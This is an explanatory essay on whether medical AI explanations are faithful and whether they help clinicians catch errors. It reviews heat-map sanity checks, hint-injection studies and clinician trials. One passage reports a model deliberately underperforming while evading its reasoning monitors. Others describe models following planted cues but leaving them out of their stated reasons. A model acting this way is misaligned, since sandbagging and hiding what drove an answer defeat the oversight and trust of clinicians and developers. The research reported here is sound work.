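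No one knows what the other 1,979 features represent. About half of the pattern 4 areas kept their grade without the named features, so some of the unnamed ones must matter. This is at least partly because pattern 4 includes a structure called a glomeruloid gland, which pathologists can name but had outlined too rarely for the researchers to give it a set of features. The training also penalised using many features for one name, so others may have stayed unnamed because the system did not need them. To find an alien concept among them, researchers would have to identify the features that change the grade, show pathologists many examples of each, and see which ones they still could not learn.

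## Whether an explanation matches what the model did

A pathologist who recognises a feature in a network may still be misled if the software lists that feature as the reason for a slide's grade when the feature did not affect the grade. The explanation would be plausible but not faithful to what the model did. Asking pathologists whether it sounds right would not reveal the problem, so researchers have to test explanations against the model itself.

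### How to test faithfulness

The most direct test is to change the feature cited in the explanation and see whether the output changes, as the engineer did when she covered the mark in the corner of the X-ray. If a heat map had highlighted the lung edge instead, she could have edited out the edge, seen that the score barely changed, and rejected the map.

This test can make a finding seem more or less important than it was. A film with a grey patch over part of the lung is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may change because of the patch itself. The output may also stay the same even though the model used the finding. The rule that flags anyone with at least ten of 20 findings counts all of them, yet it still flags a patient with 12 after a researcher deletes any one. For a patient with exactly ten, deleting any one removes the flag. The test would therefore suggest that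 none of the findings mattered for the first patient and that all of them mattered for the second, although the rule counted findings the same way for both.

Researchers can also scramble the model, replacing some or all of its trained weights with random numbers, and then produce the explanation again. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrate the idea with a model that has only two inputs:

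f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how strongly each input affects the output, so they are the explanation, and changing them changes it. If a heat map looks the same for a trained network and for one with random weights, it cannot show what the network learned.

Researchers can run several explanation methods on the same case. If the methods disagree about which finding mattered most, a doctor has no obvious way to choose between them, and even methods that agree may all be wrong.

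### Heat maps and attribution scores

According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed the scrambling test because they did not depend on the model's weights. A map can look sensible without reflecting the model if it behaves like an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without identifying anything. This would be especially misleading on a chest X-ray. The sign of a pneumothorax is itself an edge, so the map might highlight it even if the network had never learned anything about lungs.

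In 2021 Nishanth Arun and colleagues applied the test to medical networks. Five of the eight heat-map methods they tried failed it on X-rays of pneumothorax, and two failed it on X-rays of pneumonia.

Other researchers questioned the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when pictures contained several objects but only one determined the label, because its maps highlighted the right object and differed from those of a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods passed if they used the network's gradients (its sensitivities to small changes) without modifying them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reported that scrambling greatly altered the maps of a newer type of image network, though not a medical one. A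 pass shows only that the map depends on the weights, so the map may still describe their effect wrongly.

Medical researchers have often compared heat maps with doctors' markings instead. In 2022 Adriel Saporta and colleagues had radiologists outline the signs of ten conditions on chest X-rays and measured how well seven heat-map methods matched the outlines. Grad-CAM generally came closest, but all seven did worse than a separate group of radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest when the abnormality was small or had a complex shape.

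Comparing a map with the regions radiologists outlined measures the map's plausibility. If a classifier relies on a mark in the corner of the image, a faithful map will highlight that mark and match nothing the radiologists outlined. A map that highlights the lung edge they outlined will match well but be wrong about the classifier. Poor agreement can therefore mean either that the method failed to show what the classifier relied on or that the classifier relied on something the radiologists did not outline. The comparison is still useful to a hospital that wants the map to show where the disease is.

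Attribution methods also disagree with one another. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues applied six of them, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to the same non-medical predictions. The methods often ranked different inputs as most important, and the data scientists the researchers consulted had no principled way to choose among the results.

Explanation methods can disagree because they measure different things. In the severe infection example, the Shapley calculation attributed 17.5 points of risk to raised lactate, but removing that finding would lower the predicted risk by 25 points, and adding it to the baseline would raise it by 10. All three figures are correct, but a doctor who sees only one may not know what it measures.

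### Whether the facts a language model cites affect its answer

A language model can explain its answers in the language of a medical textbook. Researchers sometimes mean different things when they call such an explanation faithful. *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks* (2026) reports faithfulness rates of 91 to 96 per cent, but it counts an explanation as faithful if it is true to the text the model received. A model could quote a patient's record accurately and still have based its answer on something else.

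In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the facts that models quote affect their answers. They gave 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, taken from the MedQA collection, to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, the latest public versions at the time. Each model had to give its answer and up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then hid one quotation at a time and asked the question again.

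One question describes a baby boy with repeated bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair and bacteria trapped inside his white blood cells. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. If the infections, the hair and the blood cells all led the model to this answer, one might expect hiding them to change it. Across the 100 questions, hiding a quotation changed ChatGPT's answer only 10 per cent of the time, Claude's 12 per cent and Gemini's 11 per cent.

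Afolabi and colleagues infer from this that many of the stated steps did not produce the answers. However, most of the quoted facts may have been more than the model needed, as with the patient who had 12 findings. When the researchers hid the words "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still said that the boy had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections, so a paediatrician would have kept her diagnosis too. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that hiding one step at a time gives a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

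They also claim that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, but their own figures show the opposite. ChatGPT initially got eight questions wrong and 92 right. Removing a step corrected the wrong answers 31 per cent of the time and spoiled the right ones 5 per cent of the time. That is about 2.5 answers corrected and 4.6 spoiled, so accuracy fell from 92 per cent to 90.

A larger study came out in September 2026. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models on 150 MedQA questions with three measures:

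- The *Explanation Stability Index* is the average similarity of the model's reasoning when it answers the same question ten times.
- The *Causal Faithfulness Score* is the share of cited concepts whose removal from the question changes the answer.
- The *Perturbation Stability Score* is the share of three rewordings of the question that leave the answer unchanged.

Only 23.3 per cent of the cited concepts changed the answer when the researchers removed them. The faithfulness score averaged 0.21 for correct answers and 0.40 for incorrect ones. It was also lower when a model answered more consistently (rank correlation −0.47) and higher on harder questions. Bolla and colleagues suggest that a model which always gives the same answer may be using a stable shortcut and constructing its reasons afterwards. If so, a hospital should not trust a model's reasons merely because it gave the same answer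 ten times.

The same pattern would appear if the models reasoned well. An easy question often contains more evidence than a model needs, so the model will answer it correctly and consistently, and deleting any one finding won't change the answer. On a hard question, the answer may depend on a single finding.

Random variation could also produce the pattern, because a language model may change its answer when asked exactly the same question again. OpenBioLLM, the least accurate of the six models, departed from its usual answer in 27 per cent of repeated runs, and removing a cited concept changed its answer 28 per cent of the time. MedGemma's figures were 4 and 23 per cent, so chance seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Bolla and colleagues describe no control, such as asking the unedited question again, that would separate random variation from the effect of removing a concept.

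It is also unclear what the study removed in some cases. In a question about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini listed DiGeorge syndrome among its key factors, and the study counts this as a factor that affected the answer. But DiGeorge syndrome is the model's diagnosis, not one of the newborn's findings. The study therefore gives good reason not to treat consistency as proof of faithfulness, but it does not show that consistent answers usually rest on shortcuts.

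Bolla and colleagues also compared the models with one another and found that, on average, two models gave the same answer 81 per cent of the time but shared only 8.8 per cent of their cited concepts. When the same model answered the same question again, the overlap in cited concepts was only 3 to 14 per cent. Much of the difference between models may therefore come from how they happened to phrase their reasons rather than from different reasoning.

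### Changing the question or the reasoning

Changing a fact avoids some of the problems of deleting one, because the researcher can check whether the new fact appears in the reasoning. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, made such edits to questions from four medical collections. They changed the patient's age or sex, reversed the severity of a condition, or turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever". In one example, they replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness". Llama 3.1, a small model, still wrote about the acute form and named the same drug as before.

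In the 11 open models, 72.9 per cent of these edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer. The unchanged answers are usually not errors, because two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in nearly all of them. The unchanged reasoning is more troubling, although Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model might have processed the new fact, classed it as irrelevant and not mentioned it.

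They therefore also edited the reasoning by deleting steps, swapping important words or cutting the text short, then let the model continue from the altered version. In 11 of 14 models, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. In the nine general and medical open models, asking for an answer without any reasoning also typically made little difference to accuracy, though a few did noticeably better without it.

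Xu and colleagues call such reasoning *decorative*, meaning that it does not drive the answer. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes the process that produced the answer. Decorative reasoning may still justify the answer soundly, as when a radiologist recognises a pneumothorax at a glance and then points out the lung edge.

The results may not apply to every model or task. The researchers left the question visible when they altered the reasoning, so a model could have solved it again from scratch. Most of the open models were small, and the researchers had kept only the answers from the three commercial ones. Exam questions may also be easy to answer from memory, in which case models wouldn't need written reasoning.

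### Reasons that leave out what decided the answer

The clearest evidence of unfaithful explanations comes from adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question saying that a particular option was correct. When that option was wrong, Claude chose it for 80 of the 100 questions, ChatGPT for 74 and Gemini for 85. Claude mentioned the hint in 51 of its explanations. Software that searched for phrases such as "based on the hint" found no mentions by ChatGPT or Gemini, but it may have missed subtler ones.

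Following the hint may be reasonable, since a student might also write down an answer that her examiner had given her. But the student would know why she wrote it, whereas the models gave medical reasons for options they had mostly not chosen when there was no hint.

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) points out that doctors sometimes copy a mistaken diagnosis from one note to the next until it looks like established history. A model could take its answer from the copied diagnosis and then list the patient's symptoms as its reasons. A doctor reading them would think the symptoms had independently confirmed the diagnosis.

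Linzmayer and Elhadad added two kinds of cue to 8,627 medical questions. One was a fabricated clinical claim supporting a wrong option, and the other was a bare assertion that the wrong option was correct. All three models they tested followed the assertion more often than the fabricated claim. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the three, chose the wrong option 49 per cent of the time after the assertion and 21 per cent after the fabricated claim.

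They then compared the final response with the longer working text that reasoning models write first. On a subset of 1,153 questions, the working text of the two open models mentioned the cue in 81 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the type of cue. Final responses mentioned it in 7 to 90 per cent. GPT-5.4's responses left out the bare assertion 87 per cent of the time. Its maker withholds the full working text, so the doctor may be unable to see the part most likely to warn her. The hints that ChatGPT and Gemini did not mention may also have appeared in working text that she cannot see.

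*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint the model was given. An incomplete account may be accurate in what it includes. But if the model would have answered differently without the hint, the account leaves out what decided the output. The argument against a common basis depends on such cases, where the omitted part decides the output for a particular patient. Anyone can understand a hint, however, so these cases do not show that the omitted part is beyond human understanding.

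Fluent clinical wording is poor evidence that a model based its answer on what a doctor would use. A language model learns to produce text that resembles what doctors write, so it will most likely give an explanation that a doctor might have written, whether its answer came from the findings, a copied diagnosis or a hint. The wording will therefore look much the same whether or not the model used the concepts it mentions. Readers are more likely to question a heat map because it looks unfamiliar.

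*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models reproduce patterns of language without understanding them, and that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. It adds that the "reasoning" on a user's screen may be a summary written by a smaller model, which puts it another step away from the original computation. The paper's warning about wording is sound, but it does not settle whether models lack clinical concepts. Researchers found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku used the concept of pre-eclampsia by changing the model's internal features, not by reading its prose.

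### When the written steps matter

A language model's written reasoning is more likely to affect its answer when the task takes more steps than the model can do at once. The model's fixed number of layers limits how much it can compute before writing each token (a word or part of a word), but it can use the text it has already written as working memory.

Suppose a model calculates a dose for an 18-kilogram child. The dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, and the syrup contains 120 milligrams in 5 millilitres. The model writes that the child needs 270 milligrams, then that this is 11.25 millilitres. If a researcher changes 270 to 360 and the model continues with 15 millilitres, it must have used the written figure. A pharmacist who checks that figure is therefore checking part of the model's calculation.

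Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, ran a test of this kind on two models that answer questions about medical images. They changed one detail in a model's own reasoning, such as the side of the body or the severity of a finding, and had the model continue as if it had written the altered version. When the change implied a different answer, LLaVA-Med gave that answer 73.5 per cent of the time and MedGemma 61.6 per cent. When the researchers presented the same altered text as outside evidence, the rates were 33.3 per cent for LLaVA-Med and 55.9 per cent for MedGemma.

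Xu and colleagues found much smaller effects, perhaps because they often removed or shuffled steps that the model could reconstruct from the question. Bhowal and colleagues counted only changes that contradicted the original answer. Their result is good evidence that the text can determine the answer, but it does not show that the text describes how the model read the image. A model might write "the lung edge is visible" because of a mark in the corner of the film. Editing that sentence would still change the diagnosis, and the test would count this as a success. The first stage of a concept bottleneck model has the same weakness.

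A false cue can influence a model's answer through working text that doesn't mention the cue. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 pieces of working text in which the smallest of their three models had followed a false cue without referring to it. They cut each text off at various points, attached the beginning to the same question without the cue, and had the model finish it 30 times. When the cue had been fabricated evidence, the model typically gave the wrong answer at least half the time once it had about the first third of the text. When the cue had been a bare assertion, it needed about 70 per cent. The cue was no longer in the question, so the text must have carried its effect. A reader would have seen reasoning that helped to produce the answer, but would not have learned what had distorted it.

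A second model may detect some of these distortions. Linzmayer and Elhadad gave GPT-4.1 mini the working text of a large open model, with a description of what corrupted reasoning tends to look like. It caught 78 per cent of the answers that had followed a false cue and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean ones. It caught at most 32 per cent from final responses alone. The researchers wrote the description after studying the same data, so it would probably catch fewer in new cases. It caught 46 per cent from the working text without the description.

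Linzmayer and Elhadad cite earlier work, outside medicine, in which such monitors did well when the task forced the model to write out the behaviour being monitored, and worse when the influence was implicit. This fits the medical results. A model may write out steps for a dose calculation that someone can check, but it may not need any written steps to reach a familiar diagnosis.

Working text that is useful in one model may be less informative in the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that the written reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better able to control what it wrote and less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it deliberately underperformed without the monitors detecting it. The report does not concern medicine, and OpenAI based these findings largely on tests that instructed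 the model to evade monitoring. Still, a hospital that found one model's working text reliable would need to repeat the test on the next model.

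## Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

A hospital can test whether explanations improve doctors' decisions even if it does not know whether those explanations match what the model did. The results are easy to misread, because doctors can get more decisions right overall while catching fewer of the system's errors.

Suppose an AI system advises on 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. When a clinician sets the advice aside, she is right 70 per cent of the time, whether or not the AI is right about that patient. At first she follows half of the advice, whether it is right or wrong. For the 80 patients the AI gets right, she follows the advice on 40 and gets 28 of the other 40 right by herself. For the 20 it gets wrong, she follows the advice on ten and gets seven of the other ten right, so she makes 75 right decisions in total. The hospital then adds explanations, which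 persuade her to follow 90 per cent of the advice, again whether it is right or wrong.

| Advice she follows | Right decisions where the AI is right (of 80) | AI errors she corrects (of 20) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Half | 68 | 7 | 75 |
| 90% | 77.6 | 1.4 | 79 |
| All | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 90% of right advice, half of wrong advice | 77.6 | 7 | 84.6 |

The explanations raise her total from 75 to 79, which is a real benefit. But she now corrects 1.4 of the AI's errors instead of seven, so a hospital that counts on her to catch them has lost most of that protection. She would do slightly better by following all the advice without reading any explanations. Supporters of explanations hope for the result in the last row, where explanations persuade her only when the advice is right. She then gets 84.6 patients right, more than either she or the AI would alone.

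Researchers call it over-reliance when people follow wrong advice and under-reliance when they reject right advice. To show which of these an explanation affects, an experiment must report results for right and wrong advice separately.

### Heat maps, boxes and annotated scans

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues set out to test how wrong AI advice affects clinicians. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians, mostly doctors, nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. The clinicians had to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0 per cent of the time. For six cases they saw a model's advice, and a random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps as explanations.

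The advice came from either an ordinary model or models with a built-in fault, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The ordinary model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The faulty models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. The heat maps therefore recovered about two of the 11 points lost, with a margin of error from almost three points worse to seven points better.

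This is fairly strong evidence against relying on heat maps as a safeguard, because the faults were large and clinicians could have noticed them on the maps. Clinicians might still be able to learn to use the maps this way. Two-thirds of them did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so they may not have been looking for a fault. For comparison, in one case the clinicians saw a trusted colleague's written opinion with the right diagnosis, and they were right 81.1 per cent of the time.

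In 2024 Drew Prinster and colleagues compared two types of explanation. They showed 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest X-rays with advice that they attributed to an AI system. Some physicians saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the advice, and others saw similar X-rays from earlier patients. When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were right 92.8 per cent of the time and those who saw comparison X-rays were right 85.3 per cent of the time. When the advice was wrong, these figures fell to 23.6 and 26.1 per cent.

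If the AI were right about 80 patients in 100, physicians' overall accuracy at these rates would be 79 per cent with boxes and 73 per cent with comparison films. A hospital that looked only at the totals would choose the boxes, although they did not help physicians catch errors. Physicians also decided faster with boxes. They might have misread some of the films the AI got wrong even without its advice, so their low scores on those films do not measure exactly how often the AI misled them.

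*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each read 50 CT scans of the head, looking for bleeding. They read scans without AI, with an AI prediction alone, and with a prediction and marks on the scan. The AI was wrong on 20 per cent of the scans. Relying on the AI too little reduced the clinicians' performance more than relying on it too much.

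However, when an AI is right four times out of five, people have four times as many chances to reject good advice as to follow bad advice. In the 100-patient example, the clinician who follows half of the advice loses 12 right decisions through under-reliance and seven through over-reliance. If she follows 90 per cent of it, she loses 2.4 through under-reliance and 12.6 through over-reliance. The trial therefore shows that these clinicians followed the AI too little. If a hospital trained its clinicians to trust the AI more, over-reliance could become the larger problem.

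When the AI was right and marked the scan, the odds of a correct reading were 1.84 times the odds without AI. A reader who is right on 80 per cent of scans without AI would then be right on about 88 per cent. This compares having both correct advice and marks with having neither, so it does not show how much the marks added. Yesil gives no figure for the effect of marks when the AI was wrong, which is when they would have to help clinicians catch errors.

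### Explanations in words

Heat maps and boxes show only where to look. Tirtha Chanda and colleagues built a system that also names the features dermatologists use to recognise melanoma. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 116 clinicians diagnosed pictures of skin lesions, first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with its explanations as well. Seeing the AI's diagnosis raised their accuracy from about 66 to 72 per cent. The explanations added about one percentage point, which could easily have been chance. They did clearly increase the clinicians' confidence and their trust in the system.

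A later experiment with 76 dermatologists found a small benefit. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports that they were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with explanations than with the AI's diagnosis alone. The explanations may have helped them tell good advice from bad, or may only have led them to follow more of it. The clinician in the 100-patient example would gain the same 2.8 points by following 78 per cent of the advice instead of half, without judging any of it better. The rise in trust in the earlier experiment makes the second reading a serious possibility.

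In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of right and wrong AI advice separately. They asked 623 people without medical training to judge whether each of 12 skin lesions was a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Everyone saw its diagnosis and confidence, and some groups also saw a heat map, pictures of similar lesions or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how the advice changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

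| What people saw with the diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The more a type of explanation helped when the AI was right, the more harm it did when the AI was wrong. The loss is 1.6 times the gain in every row, give or take a tenth. We would expect roughly this if the explanations made people more willing to follow the advice without helping them judge it.

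Written explanations still gave the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the bare diagnosis, because the AI was usually right. On these figures, they would beat the bare diagnosis as long as the AI was right more than about 58 per cent of the time. But most of the improvement from AI advice came from recognising harmless moles. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether the advice made people safer, because someone who mistakes a mole for a melanoma may have an unnecessary appointment, while someone who mistakes a melanoma for a mole may die.

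The language model had to explain the AI's diagnosis even when it was wrong. In one case the AI mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, and the language model's explanation was that the two halves of the lesion did not match. This is a standard warning sign of melanoma, and the mole did look irregular. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely included made-up signs but often relied on ones that were ambiguous or only partly present. A layperson who checked such an explanation against the picture might well become more convinced of the wrong diagnosis.

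Lack and colleagues cite evidence that an explanation can increase people's trust even when its content is random. They think step-by-step reasoning makes software look like a thinker, and that people then defer to it if they also believe it knows more than they do. They argue for this view without testing it in an experiment, but the laypeople in the melanoma study behaved much as Lack and colleagues would predict.

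The best result for written explanations comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with CT or MRI images (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis, or a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each. The step-by-step argument raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working alone. The gains from the plain diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) could have been due to chance.

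Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Their figures for how often the radiologists followed the advice only partly support this. A range in the table means that the rate differed depending on whether the explanation was correct. For the list, the figures refer to the top diagnosis.

| Form of advice | GPT-4 right | Radiologists followed right advice | Radiologists followed wrong advice |
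|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument followed wrong advice far less often than those who saw the list, but about as often as those who saw a plain diagnosis. They did better than the plain-diagnosis group because they accepted more of the right advice and GPT-4 gave right advice more often when asked to work step by step. Spitzer and colleagues report that the advantage over the plain diagnosis remained after they adjusted statistically for the model's correctness. But when they kept only cases in which all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step argument no longer had a significant effect.

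The radiologists also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step argument contained a mistake (94.0 per cent) than when it did not (90.8 per cent). If they had judged the diagnosis by the argument, one would expect the opposite. They may instead have recognised the correct diagnosis when they saw it, which would be useful but would not depend on the quality of the reasoning.

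The result for the list is surprising because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so the radiologist stops thinking of others. But GPT-4 put the wrong diagnosis first in seven of the 20 cases, and in three of those the right one was further down the list. The radiologists therefore often stayed with the first diagnosis even when the list included the right one.

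### Whether expertise protects people

In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians to name the skin disease shown in a photograph. With AI advice, the share of cases in which the physicians' first diagnosis was right rose by 21.5 percentage points. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whatever type of explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects people from wrong advice. The study was published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

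But before they saw any advice, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who changed "eczema" to the AI's equally mistaken "ringworm" for a case of Lyme disease would have followed wrong advice without any effect on her score. The laypeople had only two answers to choose from and began at 69.7 per cent, so their accuracy could fall much further.

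Xu and colleagues also count people as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. A physician who rejected all the wrong advice but could not name the right disease would therefore count as deferential. They report that deferential physicians had been less accurate to begin with, but this definition alone would produce some link between deference and lower accuracy.

Their comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether or not it was right. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people with the least medical knowledge are the most likely to be misled. That seems likely, and it matters outside hospitals because one person in three used AI chatbots for health advice, according to a KFF poll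 cited in DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

Faulty advice can also mislead experts. The accuracy of Jabbour's clinicians fell by 11 percentage points with the faulty models, and Prinster's physicians, most of them radiologists, misread about three-quarters of the films on which the advice was wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both of the effects in its title. In the experiment with 76 dermatologists, those with more experience gained no more from explanations than the others. Experts may be safest when they can make the diagnosis without help, which is also when they need advice least.

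The benefit of written explanations relative to other advice also differed between studies. They were the most helpful form of advice for Spitzer's radiologists but the least helpful for the primary care physicians in the skin study, adding 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the diagnosis alone, though chance could explain that difference. The source of the diagnosis may be part of the reason. GPT-4 gave the radiologists its own diagnosis, which was right more often when the model worked through the case in steps. In the skin study, a language model wrote a justification for another system's diagnosis, which could not make that diagnosis more accurate.

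With the written explanations, the primary care physicians' confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI, and it stayed higher than with the other types of explanation when the AI was wrong. This could help patients if unsure physicians refer them to a dermatologist, but the experiment could not measure that benefit because it had no option to refer.

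A hospital also has to decide when to show the AI's advice. Hatherley and colleagues suggested that doctors record their own judgement first, and Xu and colleagues recommend the same. People were generally more deferential when they saw the AI's diagnosis before making their own. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share who were deferential rose by 19 percentage points. Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research, in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect when seen afterwards.

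Both findings could be true, because an early suggestion has more influence, which helps when it is right and harms when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues found no difference in final accuracy whether doctors saw the suggestion before or after giving their own answer, so asking doctors to record their answer first seems to sacrifice little accuracy. It would also show the hospital how often doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice.

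### What clinicians ask for when they disagree

Clinicians must be prepared to examine disagreements with an AI system to catch its errors or their own. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 studies based on interviews, focus groups and observation. One of them, by Jussupow and colleagues, followed 14 radiologists at a German hospital who used an AI system to diagnose strokes. Some examined the system's results whether these confirmed or contradicted their own. Others used it mainly for reassurance when it agreed with them, and a third group found no benefit in it.

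*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) examines what clinicians do when a system, AICare, lets them investigate its risk estimates. AICare estimates risks for patients with kidney failure and the risk of premature birth for pregnant women. It plots each patient's risk over successive visits and lists the findings that contributed most to the estimate. The clinician can open each finding to see how it has changed and compare it with other patients' results. A language model adds a written recommendation.

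Sixteen clinicians used AICare on test cases. Senior clinicians examined the data more often, looking for faults in the system's logic, while junior ones used its layout to organise their own analysis. The clinicians reported less mental effort and more confidence with AICare, but they were no more accurate. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate change in accuracy. More confidence without more accuracy is still a reason for caution, because a confident clinician may be less likely to ask for a second opinion.

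In interviews, the clinicians said that disagreeing with the system did not necessarily destroy their trust in it. If the system had plausible evidence for a result that surprised them, they sometimes reconsidered their own view. They wanted it to do more in these cases, such as suggest a follow-up test or link the finding to the relevant clinical guideline.

Mingels and Penders (2026) found similar requests when they reanalysed interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts. The experts tended to offer technical details and performance measures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and what to do in response. The clinicians also reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors. A doctor who thinks the system is wrong may therefore need someone to call as much as she needs an explanation.

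For *AI in medical diagnosis*, Göndöcs and Dörfler (2024) interviewed 17 dermatologists about melanoma. The four main themes were explainability, responsibility, how the dermatologists chose to interact with AI, and the new way of thinking AI requires. Eleven of the 17 worked at a clinic where the interviewer was operational director, which may have affected what they said. In a study included in Kuo and colleagues' review, 20 doctors and nurses who used a sepsis warning system were generally willing to trust it without fully understanding it.

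Patients and doctors may want different kinds of explanation. In *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), physicians and people standing in for patients judged explanations of diagnoses. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins were considerably more satisfied than the physicians with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result. For the teacher with cancer, one such explanation is that normal albumin would have changed it.

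Clinicians' satisfaction with an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them catch errors. The radiologists in Spitzer's study rated the three forms of advice about equally helpful, but they followed wrong advice at least twice as often with the list as with either of the others. A hospital that chose its explanations by surveying its staff could easily have chosen the list.

The requests for follow-up tests are more promising, because a test can show that the advice is wrong whether or not the explanation is faithful. An explanation can also help the doctor choose where to test. If the classifier flags a pneumothorax and draws a box around the top of the left lung, she can place an ultrasound probe over that area and check whether the lung slides normally against the chest wall.

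## Whether a decision can be audited without being explained

The ultrasound scan would show whether the classifier was right to flag the film, even if nobody knew why it had done so. Checking an answer is often easier than following how it was reached. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm the answer, however someone found it. On this argument, a hospital could check a medical AI system's conclusions without examining its reasoning. The check would have to be independent of the system, give a result in time to be useful, and apply to the conclusion in question. Only some medical decisions have such a check.

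### Which conclusions can be checked

Decisions about suspected tumours are the easiest to audit, because a pathologist can usually tell from a tissue sample within days whether the tumour is cancer. But doctors take samples only when they suspect cancer. If a system wrongly clears a mammogram, nobody does a biopsy, and the cancer comes to light only when the woman develops symptoms or a later scan shows it. A hospital that looked only at its biopsies would learn how many of the system's flags were false but not how many cancers the system had missed.

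A forecast of risk is harder to check. British GPs use a formula called QRISK to estimate a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years, and they usually offer a statin if the risk is above 10 per cent. If the formula puts a man's risk at 12 per cent, whether he has a heart attack can't show if the estimate was right, so researchers can only check the formula on groups. Of 1,000 people with a score of 12 per cent, about 120 should develop the disease, but researchers must wait ten years to count them, and many will have taken statins because of their scores. If statins prevented a quarter of the cases, only 90 people would develop the disease, and the formula would seem to have overestimated the risk.

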